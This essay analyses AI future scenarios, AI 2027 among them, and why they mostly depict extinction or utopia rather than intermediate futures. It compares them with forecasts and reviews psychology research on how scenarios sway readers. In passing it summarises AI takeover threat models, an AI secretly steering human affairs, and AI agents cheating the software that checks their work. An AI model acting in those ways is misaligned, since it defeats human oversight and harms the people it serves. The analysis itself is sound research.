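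The office designed its method to produce contrast. For its first set, which it developed in 2023 and published in 2025, it chose five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme but plausible outcomes, which made 32 combinations. After removing the incoherent ones, the team had a shortlist of 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The update keeps the method and most of the uncertainties, so the tally includes only the update to avoid counting one project twice.

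*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is another explorative set of scenarios, chosen partly for being diverse and thought-provoking. The tally uses only the four endings of the first two scenarios, Plateau and Big AI, in which AI remains short of full autonomy. This selection favours intermediate outcomes, so the calculations below also show the result if all six other endings are extreme.

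In Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data. In one ending, "A bright winter", a leading company's largest training run brings only modest improvements in 2027. AI shares crash and start-ups close, but doctors, programmers and others keep using the tools they have. By 2029 most people see AI as one useful technology among many.

In the other Plateau ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the same training run succeeds. A rival company publishes a similar model with safeguards against misuse, and a research group removes the safeguards within months. Criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. The story stops in mid-2029, with people more suspicious and better defended than before.

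Both Plateau endings are easy to code as intermediate, though life would be very different in each. Big AI is harder to code. In one of its endings, digital workers drive economic growth at the expense of labour and ethics. In the other, "Silicon blackmail", a few companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. This would be a catastrophe by the tally's definition if the companies' power were permanent, but it counts as intermediate because their power isn't described as permanent.

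The Centre sees even its milder scenarios as different from the present. It argues that non-disruptive futures are unlikely because even wide use of current AI could change work and culture. In its Plateau scenario, AI progress slows by late 2026. That slowdown has not happened, but this does not affect how the scenario's endings are coded.

Policy-oriented scenario sets don't always focus on moderate futures. *AI National Security Scenarios* discusses dangers that include a global war between AI powers, a worldwide tyranny under whoever controls AI, and a superintelligence that escapes human control. At least the last of these is also the danger in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

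### How a 2030 deadline favours the middle

Both sets of policy scenarios in the tally end in 2029 or 2030, which makes them much more likely to be coded as intermediate. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), written for business leaders, uses the same horizon. Scenarios that end this soon are practical for people who have to make plans, but we can learn little from them about where AI eventually leads.

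The race ending of *AI 2027* shows how much the date can matter. Suppose that the story had stopped at one of three points:

| Last date in the story | The world at that point | Code |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | A booming economy, friendlier politics and impressive new apps | Intermediate |
| December 2029 | Cures for most diseases, no poverty and unprecedented global stability | Utopia |
| Mid-2030 | An AI has killed almost everyone | Catastrophe |

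The ending receives a different code at each of the three dates, although the plot is the same. By the first date, humans had probably lost their last chance to keep control, but most did not know it. The Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, in which companies race ahead with AI that is not fully under control, could likewise describe an early stage of either *AI 2027* ending.

Slow loss of control raises the same problem over a longer period. If people gradually leave more decisions to AI, there may be no single date on which a comfortable intermediate future becomes permanent disempowerment. Whether a scenario looks intermediate or catastrophic will then depend on whether it stops partway through this process or follows it to the end.

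### Catalogues of possible futures

Some works try to cover the range of possibilities instead of telling one story. Aaronson and Barak's Five Worlds includes three intermediate futures, or two if AI-Dystopia is permanent.

*60+ Possible Futures* is an online list that grew to 73 entries with readers' suggestions. It draws partly on an earlier set of aftermath scenarios from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. In 22 entries nobody builds AGI, for reasons that range from an international treaty to sabotage by aliens. The tally leaves these out because few give AI much of a role. The other 51 fall under four headings.

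| Heading for futures with AGI | Entries | Catastrophe | Intermediate | Utopia | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We die | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| We survive, and things are somewhat normal | 23 | 1 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| We survive as very different humans | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| We survive, and the universe gets optimised | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

One entry in the "somewhat normal" group counts as a catastrophe here, because an AI with its own goals keeps some humans alive much as a zoo keeps animals. In the unresolved entry, an AI secretly steers human affairs because it has decided that this is best. In another entry, AI does all the work and shares the proceeds fairly, and everyone lives in leisure. It counts as intermediate here, in line with the list's heading, but many people would call it a utopia.

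In the group of very different humans, the four intermediate entries include a society where much of the population lives as computer simulations and one where people gradually connect their minds to one another. In one unresolved entry, AI keeps everyone in endless, passive bliss by stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. Some people would regard that as paradise, and others as the end of everything worthwhile about human life.

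The compiler offered to add any future that did not substantially overlap with the others and seemed to have at least a 0.01% chance. Small differences can therefore create new entries. In two of the eight futures in which everyone dies, an AI turns humanity into paperclips, and the two differ only in whether the AI is conscious. Merging them would slightly raise the share of futures that depict an intermediate outcome.

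Catalogues may also miss some of the most plausible intermediate outcomes, because a list of distinct types tends to leave out mixtures. A mixture of good and bad entries will often be intermediate. One commenter suggested that the real future would combine several entries, and described AI developing alongside enhanced humans, with close calls, political struggles and some people left behind. The Government Office for Science also expects its own scenarios to overlap in reality.

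On the interactive site *Singularity Possibilities Map*, users answer about 20 questions on AI, politics and power, then see the future that their beliefs imply. Its 28 possible outcomes, grouped into 13 families, range from shared abundance to the ruin of civilisation, with plateaus and standoffs in between. The site is not in the tally, which covers only fixed texts, but it is another sign that people who try to list all the possibilities usually include intermediate ones.

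### What the share depends on

The share of intermediate outcomes in published scenarios can be higher or far lower than the share in forecasts, depending on which endings we count and how much weight we give each work.

| Way of counting | Depicted share |
|---|---|
| All 68 endings | 53% |
| The 17 endings outside *60+ Possible Futures* | 65% |
| Average of the six works, each with equal weight | 48% |
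| The same average if the Centre's other six endings are all extreme | 38% |
| Average of the four works that do not stop around 2030 by design | 27% |
| *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* only | 0% |

Counting every ending separately favours authors who write many short scenarios. A two-sentence future in a list counts as much as the whole of *AI 2040*. Giving each work equal weight avoids this, though it gives a forum list as much influence as a government report. The second method seems better for most purposes, because a typical reader comes across works rather than separate endings.

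The 27% average is the best figure to compare with AI researchers' long-run expectations. In 2023, researchers gave intermediate outcomes 68%, which is 41 percentage points higher. But the 27% average comes from only four works, two of them by the same organisation. Counting those two, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, as one work raises the average to 36% and reduces the gap to 32 points. Leaving out AI-Fizzle, which the researchers' question ruled out, lowers the Five Worlds share from 60% to 50% and the four-work average from 27% to 25%.

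Four of the six works depict intermediate futures, and in three of those four, most of the coded endings are intermediate. Writers on AI neglect these futures most in detailed stories about the long run.

### Which scenarios people read

Government and think-tank scenario sets include more intermediate outcomes than the best-known narratives. In the tally, eight of the nine endings from the Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations are intermediate, compared with none of the three from *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. The comparison covers only four works, and the government and think-tank sets have much earlier deadlines than the narratives, so it can't show that the type of institution explains the difference.

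The format explains the pattern at least as well. Aaronson and Barak are academics writing on a blog, and *60+ Possible Futures* is a forum post, yet about half or more of the futures they describe are intermediate. Both works present several futures side by side, as the policy sets do. A single detailed narrative can follow only one path, and *AI 2027* has only two, one where the attempt to control AI fails and one where it succeeds.

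Patchy evidence suggests that *AI 2027* is the most widely read of the six. US Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read it. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, it made the team famous worldwide. Less than a day after its release, a Chinese technology outlet had published a summary under a headline about superintelligence taking over the world and humans becoming "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. The headline did not mention the scenario's other ending.

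*AI 2040* also had a prominent launch. On the day of its release, Axios' *First look* (2026) presented it as a warning to slow the race to superintelligence and quoted Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, on the "really scary status quo". Its place among the most widely read scenarios is based on this coverage and the fame of its predecessor.

The depicted share of 0% for these two works reflects one small group's decisions, so it is poor evidence of what scenario writers usually do.

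That group has also influenced other writers, including CFG, which sought informal feedback from *AI 2027* and other existing projects while preparing its scenarios. CFG still wrote several intermediate endings instead of copying the two extremes in *AI 2027*.

The policy sets probably have far fewer readers, but some of those readers make decisions. The Government Office for Science says that departments across the British government have used its first set to test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. A scenario that officials use while writing a policy could matter more than one that many more people read out of curiosity.

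Few writers have described an intermediate future in as much detail as *AI 2027* describes its extremes. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) notes that many people have proposed other ways to manage the arrival of superintelligence, but that nobody has published a scenario for one nearly as detailed as Plan A. He would like to see a large set of competing scenarios, including both predictions and recommendations. The Centre's Plateau endings are a modest start on describing intermediate futures. They include dates, companies and political reactions, but cover only about two years after the paths divide.

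## Are there good reasons for scenarios to leave the middle out?

Writers have good reasons to depict extreme futures, but few of those reasons justify leaving out intermediate ones. Extinction would be such a large loss that it deserves attention even at a low probability, and some writers expect an extreme outcome. The strongest argument for leaving out the middle is that an intermediate future would not last, because superhuman AI would eventually push it to one extreme or the other. If that is right, forecasters and scenario writers may differ partly because they are describing different dates.

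### Weighing probability by consequence

A simple way to divide attention between possible futures is to multiply the probability of each by the loss it would cause. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance and would cause a loss of 100 units, while an intermediate outcome has a 65% chance and would cause an average loss of 10 units. The expected losses are 10 and 6.5 units, so the catastrophe deserves more attention even though it is less than a sixth as likely.

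The result is easy to reverse. Intermediate outcomes have the larger expected loss if their average loss is more than 15.4 units, or if the chance of catastrophe is below 6.5%. The table keeps the expected loss from intermediate outcomes at 6.5 units and varies the expected loss from catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Intermediate outcomes' part of the total |
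|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 39% |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 57% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters on extinction by 2100) | 100 | 0.38 | 94% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

The last row is for people who count all the future generations that extinction would prevent. For them, extinction outweighs the intermediate outcomes at almost any probability. A superforecaster who accepts the 0.38% estimate would have to consider extinction more than 171 times as bad as the average intermediate outcome to reach the same conclusion, and that is a moral judgement that better forecasts can't settle.

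The average loss of 10 units is also debatable, since many intermediate futures would be better than the present. In 2023, AI researchers gave an 18% probability to outcomes that were bad on balance and 9% to extremely bad ones. If a bad outcome is a loss of 10 units, an extremely bad one is a loss of 100, and other outcomes involve no loss, the expected loss is 1.8 units from bad outcomes and 9 from extremely bad ones. The two would be equal if a bad intermediate future were half as bad as extinction.

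Even when catastrophe has the highest expected loss, this reasoning usually still justifies giving intermediate outcomes some attention. In the original example, they deserve 39% of it. But a writer with time for one long scenario will choose one subject, and if every writer chooses the one with the highest expected loss, nobody covers the rest.

Expected loss also measures only the size of a problem, but a writer should care about how much another scenario would help. If a good scenario about catastrophe could avert 1% of the expected loss from it, that would save 0.1 units, while a good scenario about intermediate outcomes that could avert 10% of their expected loss would save 0.65. These percentages are invented, and someone who thinks governments neglect extinction far more than unemployment could reasonably reverse them.

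### Scenarios as tests and as plans

Regulators test whether banks could survive a deep recession because a milder test would miss the weak banks. In doing so, they are not predicting a deep recession. Scenarios that test AI policies can be severe for the same reason, and they should not be read as forecasts either.

But a test can be too severe to be useful. If a regulator's stress test assumed that all money became worthless, every bank would fail, and the regulator would not learn which ones held too little capital. A story in which AI kills everyone can test plans to prevent that, but it is little help in judging whether unemployment insurance, elections or hospitals would cope with advanced AI. Officials who want to test those need harsh intermediate scenarios, such as mass unemployment or a long campaign of cyberattacks.

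Scenario planners have a traditional reason to avoid a middle case. Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Shell, warned in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) against sets of three scenarios, because people tend to see the middle one as the most likely and treat it as a forecast. This justifies leaving out a bland compromise between two more interesting stories, but it is a weak reason to leave out intermediate AI outcomes, which can be dramatic and very different from one another. The British Government Office for Science avoids the problem by offering several contrasting intermediate futures, none of them an obvious average of the others.

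Other scenarios are meant to find out what a good or bad outcome would require. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team added a hopeful ending partly to work out what success would look like. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They tried to write a good ending in which people had more than two or three months to make AI safe, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Lifland considers that failure a useful result. These reasons would also have justified a third, mixed ending, which would have made the team look even less certain.

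*AI 2040* ends well because it recommends a policy, Plan A, and readers need to see what the policy is supposed to achieve. In a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said the team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. By these estimates, the policy has about a 4–17% chance of being adopted and avoiding catastrophe. A policy can be worth recommending even if it is unlikely to succeed, but readers who mistake the story for a forecast will be far too hopeful.

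The team also wrote short scenarios for three less cooperative policies. In the first, American companies race ahead without restraint. In the second, the United States gives up some of its lead over China to adopt modest safety rules. In the third, it also tries to hold back Chinese AI, possibly through sabotage. A long scenario can include alternatives this way with much less work than telling each one in full.

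### What the authors themselves expect

Some authors depict extremes because they think extremes are likely. On a podcast at the launch of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo put the probability of doom at 70%, which leaves at most 30% for utopia and every intermediate outcome combined. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, put doom at 20% and described himself as the most optimistic of the authors.

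In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he sees a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for example by a cruel regime or a nuclear war. That adds 24 percentage points (30% of the remaining 80%). He also gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to the people living in it.

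If these outcomes don't overlap, only 16% remains for anything else. But Alexander thinks half of the utopian futures would not look like utopia to us. People might be very happy but have lost important parts of human life. Counting those futures as intermediate raises the figure to 36%. Both figures are rough because Alexander did not present his estimates as a complete list of outcomes, and only the utopia estimate has a fixed date.

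These beliefs alone could explain the endings of *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. If someone with a middle share between 16% and 36% drew three endings at random, there would be a 26–59% chance that none was intermediate. With the AI researchers' 68%, the chance would be about 3%. The team did not draw its endings at random, but according to the introduction to *AI 2027*, it wrote that story one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, then discarded it and started again.

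Beliefs about AI probably also affect who writes detailed scenarios. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen worked full-time on *AI 2027*, which took more than a year from the first draft to publication. People who expect AI to have mixed and manageable effects have less reason to spend a year describing them. Some of the scenario's close readers hold even stronger views. In its commentary, MIRI says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

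But the story was faster than most of its authors expected. Alexander calls it "an 80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast. Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 partly because changing the story would have been a lot of work, and it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year.

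The two lead authors have greatly changed their median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence will arrive over the years, as AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication of *AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
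| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland wrote the post because newspapers, including the *Guardian*, had reported the later dates as if the team had postponed a confident prediction. Some had compared the year the team previously considered most likely with its new median, which exaggerated the change. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research, an earlier milestone, was the end of 2028.

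An unusually fast scenario can still have an ending that its authors consider likely. The scenario Alexander considers most likely is slower than *AI 2027*. Artificial general intelligence arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and humans lose the ability to stop it around then or in the early 2040s. By that time, researchers have learned to make AI trustworthy, so things turn out well. The intermediate period lasts about a decade in this scenario, compared with months in *AI 2027*.

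### Turning points and slow change

A writer who picks the most likely event at every step will produce a story that is too calm. Lifland gave the example on AXRP of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month, the best guess is that it won't. Over the five years that *AI 2027* covers, though, the chance of no such event is only about 16%, and the expected number is nearly two. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few upheavals. Adding more would have given critics more to attack, since each specific upheaval is unlikely.

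This is a sound reason to include dramatic events in a scenario, but not to give it an extreme ending. A war, a market crash or a sudden ban could keep a society from reaching utopia or extinction just as easily as it could lead to either.

Dramatic events are also easier to turn into a story than gradual change. The vote that divides the two endings of *AI 2027* has a date, a small cast and clear consequences. A writer would have to work harder to keep readers interested in thirty years of falling wages in some occupations, improving medicine and weakening friendships. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. A realistic scenario of an intermediate future might therefore need to tell several stories at once.

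We can only guess how much this influences writers. The *AI 2027* team did choose the year in which its story was set based on how much work rewriting would take, so practical constraints can shape a scenario's content. But intermediate futures can have turning points too. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, for example, AI agents learn to cheat the software that checks their work, and Europe gains ground as American investment stalls. Such stories may be rare because they are hard to write, but that doesn't make them less useful to readers.

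### The case that intermediate futures do not last

The argument for depicting extremes that depends least on a writer's purposes or tastes is that intermediate futures may be unstable. A world with superhuman AI might stay in an intermediate state for a time but eventually move to one extreme or the other.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this view. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes "technological maturity" as a state in which humanity has come close to the maximum feasible productivity and control over nature. A civilisation that reaches this state and uses its abilities well could flourish on an unprecedented scale. One that dies out, never reaches it or reaches it with badly flawed values has suffered an existential catastrophe. On this account, few outcomes fall between the two over a long enough period.

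But that conclusion follows partly from the definitions. If humanity lived comfortably for a million years with roughly today's technology, Bostrom would count this as permanent stagnation, a form of existential catastrophe, but many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey would surely have called it "on balance good" or "more or less neutral".

In *AI Impacts Survey*, a review of the 2023 results, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, the result might be wonderful or might end everything worthwhile, but it can't be neutral. The one exception he can imagine is that someone builds a superintelligence, uses it to stop anyone else from building one, and otherwise leaves the world alone. The long gap between the researchers' dates for tasks and for occupations also makes him suspect that many of them didn't think about what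 the years in between would be like.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who chose "more or less neutral" because they pictured ordinary life continuing. It is less convincing against someone who expected enormous gains and losses that roughly cancel out. It also concerns only one of the three intermediate answers. Moving all of the 21% that researchers gave to the neutral answer to the two extremes would reduce the middle share from 68% to 47%. Reducing it much further would also require arguing against "on balance good" and "on balance bad".

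Alexander applies similar reasoning to one bad future, in which AI takes most jobs and leaves a permanent underclass. On Astral Codex Ten, he gives only a 20% chance that such an underclass would last more than a generation. He expects it to exist only from when AI takes people's jobs until AI either kills everyone or makes everyone rich.

In other accounts, the world moves towards an extreme slowly. Jedlička summarises two from 2025. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which AI replaces workers, fills the culture with its own output and takes over the running of the state, until institutions no longer serve human interests. In Kasirzadeh's version, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption build up until society collapses. In both accounts, people could live for years in what looks like an intermediate future before reaching the extreme.

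### Why they might last after all

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, a short essay, is a direct reply to the idea that the future will be worth either almost nothing or almost everything it could be. Its author expects the future to look more like the present, as a compromise between many parties, and gives four reasons:

- AI will approach the level at which it could disempower humanity gradually, and weaker AIs will by then have changed the world in ways that make it more resilient.
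- AI's abilities are uneven, so there could be superhuman mathematicians and scientists that are not superhuman at anything else.
- Making AI safe may be fairly easy, but humanity is unlikely to use it for a hugely ambitious moral project that would bring the best possible future.
- People will be able to trade with AIs more easily than is often supposed.

The first two reasons mostly concern how AI develops rather than where it ends up. Gradual progress gives people time to adapt but can still lead to an extreme, and uneven abilities may become more even. The third reason is that people who can build paradise may disagree about what it is or prefer something more modest. This reason is stronger because it could apply indefinitely. The fourth depends on AIs continuing to want something humans can offer, which is hard to guarantee once machines do every task better and more cheaply. The essay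 briefly lists all four and offers little evidence for them.

The essay also measures value as a percentage of the best possible future. A world at 30% could still be far better than anything in human history. The essay would place that world in the middle, but many readers would call it a utopia, so the two sides disagree less than it appears from their graphs.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to the gradual accounts because people in them hardly resist. Both accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse, such as job losses that reduce workers' influence and so lead to further automation, but no feedback that would slow it. Historically, threatened groups have organised. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for limits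 on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than their predecessors.

Institutions could also limit some of the disruption. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's worker protection and social security may soften the effects of job losses, and that China's government can control how companies deploy AI. Early decisions can be hard to reverse, as with Britain's choice of a standard railway gauge in 1846, so societies might lock in a mediocre but tolerable way of living with AI.

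These arguments show that a slide to the extreme isn't inevitable, but not that the middle is stable. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The paper's main prediction is a "social singularity" in which the mere expectation of superhuman AI causes a sudden break in society, possibly through major conflict. Good institutions in one region would also do little to stop an AI built elsewhere from killing everyone.

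A deliberate pause is the most concrete way to keep the world in an intermediate state. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful to stop, and thinks a good one could gain 20 to 50 years. He still leaves his estimate of doom at 20%, mainly because a pause would mostly delay the outcome, and estimates of doom don't count delay as a benefit. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that under Plan A the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had learned to make superintelligence safe. A 50-year pause would greatly change a forecast of the world in 2050 but would matter very little to someone asking about the eventual outcome.

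### How much depends on the date

A toy model shows how large that difference can be. Suppose every world is intermediate at the end of 2026, a fixed percentage of the remaining intermediate worlds tip into utopia or catastrophe each year, and none come back. At 3% a year, the share still intermediate after *t* years is 0.97^*t*. The table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

| Worlds that tip each year | Still intermediate in 2030 | In 2050 | In 2100 |
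|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 79% | 48% |
| 3% | 89% | 48% | 10% |
| 10% | 66% | 8% | 0.04% |

At 3%, someone asked about 2050 would give intermediate outcomes a 48% chance, and someone asked about 2100 would give them 10%. These answers rest on the same assumptions and differ only because of the date, even though the second person seems to expect more extreme outcomes.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the rate never changes. If societies learn to manage AI, the danger of tipping should fall. If the rate starts at 3% and shrinks by a twentieth of its value each year, the intermediate share is 65% in 2050 and 55% in 2100, and it never drops much below that. If more capable AI makes the world less stable, the rate rises instead, and the middle disappears sooner than the table shows. Much of the dispute about whether intermediate futures last is about whether the rate will rise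 or fall.

Existing forecasts fit a low or falling rate of tipping better than a constant 3% a year. AI researchers gave intermediate outcomes 68% "in the long run", but at 3% a year the share would drop below that after only 13 years. The researchers may have been thinking of a much nearer future than their question suggested. Metaculus forecasters gave the three intermediate worlds 64% by 2050, and Manifold users gave them between 50% and 57% by 2150. If both groups held the same views, these forecasts would imply that only 0.1% to 0.25% of intermediate worlds tip each year after 2050. That estimate is very rough because the two sites have different users and incentives.

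Part of the gap between forecasts and scenarios may therefore come from a difference in dates, especially where a forecast stops in 2050 and a scenario describes humanity's final condition. This can't explain the gap for *AI 2027* or *AI 2040*, which reach their extremes by about 2030 and 2040. If 3% of the remaining intermediate worlds reached an extreme each year, 89% of worlds would still be intermediate in 2030 and 65% in 2040. These two works differ from the forecasts on how soon superhuman AI will arrive and how quickly it will then decide the outcome.

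## Does reading mostly extreme scenarios change what people think is likely?

Reading mostly extreme scenarios probably makes extreme futures seem somewhat more likely, at least to people who are new to the subject. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have published an experiment on readers of *AI 2027* or a similar story. In experiments since the 1970s, people have judged events more likely after imagining them, reading about them in detail or considering their parts one by one. In a few experiments on AI, people thought catastrophe more likely after reading headlines or hearing arguments, but the shifts were mostly small.

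The analogy is weaker still for intermediate outcomes, because none of the AI experiments asked people to divide 100% among catastrophe, utopia and everything in between. If someone raises their probability of catastrophe by six percentage points, the experiments don't show whether those points came from intermediate outcomes or from utopia.

### Imagining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Students who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the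 team would be invited to a major post-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

Some students also had to explain how the imagined event came about, but this made no further difference, so Carroll concluded that imagining the event was enough. On this account, people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

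Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found similar effects for events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. In another experiment, some homeowners heard about the advantages of cable television, and others imagined themselves enjoying it. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with 20% of the others.

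The two endings of *AI 2027* are much easier to picture than most intermediate futures. If imagining an outcome affects readers as it affected Carroll's students, both endings should seem more likely to them afterwards. But in Carroll's second experiment, the effect appeared for one question and not for a closely related one. The cable television result may also have little to do with judgments of probability, since people who imagine a pleasant purchase may want it more.

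### Adding detail and listing the parts

A detailed story can seem more likely than a simpler statement, even when the story is only one way the statement could come true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14% and the second group's averaged 0.47% (geometric means).

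The second figure should have been lower, because relations could also have broken down without an invasion. But the invasion gave a reason for the breakdown, which made the whole sequence more believable. A scenario about AI can have the same effect. "AI kills almost everyone by 2035" covers every way that could happen. Adding that a company two months ahead of a Chinese rival votes to keep using an AI it distrusts makes the scenario easier to believe, but also less probable, because it now covers only some of those ways.

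The error depends on how the question is worded. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of participants gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did.

The unpacking effect is a rise in how likely people judge something to be when they consider its parts separately or read a more detailed description of it. Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford undergraduates to estimate the chances of different causes of death for a randomly chosen American. Students put the chance of a natural cause at 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates averaged 22%, 18% and 33%, for a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%, so the separate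 estimates for all causes added up to 126%.

Unpacking is related to partition dependence, the tendency to shift estimates towards an even split across the answer options, but the two can occur separately. Unpacking can raise people's probability estimates by reminding them of possibilities they had overlooked, even if they never consider an even split.

Unpacking can make extreme or intermediate futures seem more likely, depending on which ones writers divide into specific scenarios. *60+ Possible Futures* lists eight ways for humanity to die and 23 ways to survive with life somewhat normal, so a reader who considered every entry might well give intermediate outcomes a higher probability than before. The effect also depends on how typical the examples are. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people gave death from disease a lower probability when the question listed untypical examples,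 such as cirrhosis, than when it listed none. By analogy, a reader whose main example of an AI catastrophe is a machine that turns humanity into paperclips might conclude that catastrophe is unlikely.

### When experts' probabilities add up to 158%

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts, describes testing a related problem on specialists. He asked them to think through many possible futures for Canada, including the country's break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Consultants sell such exercises as a cure for overconfidence because the exercises make clients consider how they might be wrong.

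According to Econlib (2006), an economics website that summarised the chapter, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards they rated almost every outcome as more likely, and for Canada the average expert's probabilities added up to 158%. The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen.

The effect was strongest among open-minded experts who specialised in the country in question. Experts with one big theory about politics tended to dismiss the odd possibilities, which protected them from this mistake, although Tetlock found them worse forecasters in general. People who read AI scenarios carefully and try to keep an open mind may therefore be more susceptible than people who find the subject silly.

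Tetlock's experts considered a wide range of futures, so unpacking raised the probabilities they gave to most of them. Suppose instead that a reader sees only extreme AI scenarios. The reader starts with 15% for catastrophe, 65% for an intermediate outcome and 20% for utopia, and vivid descriptions multiply the two extreme probabilities by 1.58 without changing the intermediate one. The total is now 120%. If the reader notices and scales everything back to 100%, the probability of an intermediate outcome falls from 65% to 54%.

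That 11-point fall is only an illustration, since 1.58 was the average inflation in one exercise about Canada. But it shows why the choice of scenarios matters more than their vividness. If all three outcomes were inflated by the same factor, scaling back to 100% would restore the original figures.

### What several scenarios do to a forecast

Researchers have also studied people who read scenarios and then make a forecast. Most of these studies are about business or social trends. They usually measure how accurate or confident people are, and rarely measure how likely people think the described future is.

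In an early study, Schnaars and Topol (1987) had people forecast from past data with the help of optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios. The scenarios made the forecasters more confident but no more accurate, according to *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019). In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) found that confidence also rose when people forecast a range instead of a single number.

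Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast things such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next fifty years. Any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than one. Kuhn and Sniezek measured uncertainty separately, and someone can be more confident of having made a good forecast while still allowing for a wide range of results. The number and type of scenarios did affect how uncertain people were.

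Paul Schoemaker, a business strategy researcher, had found in 1993 that his MBA students widened the ranges around their forecasts after working with scenarios, a more encouraging result. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggest that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group and because his students were forecasting matters they knew well, such as their own companies' market share.

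Phadnis and his co-authors then studied experts making real decisions. Executives, government planners and others attended workshops on which roads, railways and ports a region would need over the next 30 years. Each expert worked through one scenario in the morning and saw the others after lunch. At a state transport department, the experts changed 55% of their 343 judgments by the end of the day, but their overall pattern of confidence was no different. At an ocean port, the experts changed 69.5% of 285 judgments, and their average confidence moved only from 0.811 to 0.814.

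After discussing a scenario, experts became more favourable to an investment if it was useful in that scenario and less favourable if it was wasteful. The workshops had no control group either, so some of these changes may have come from answering the same question twice. Still, the result suggests that a fair test of *AI 2027* should measure which beliefs change and in which direction, because an average confidence score could stay the same even if many readers changed their minds.

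### Two extremes and nothing between them

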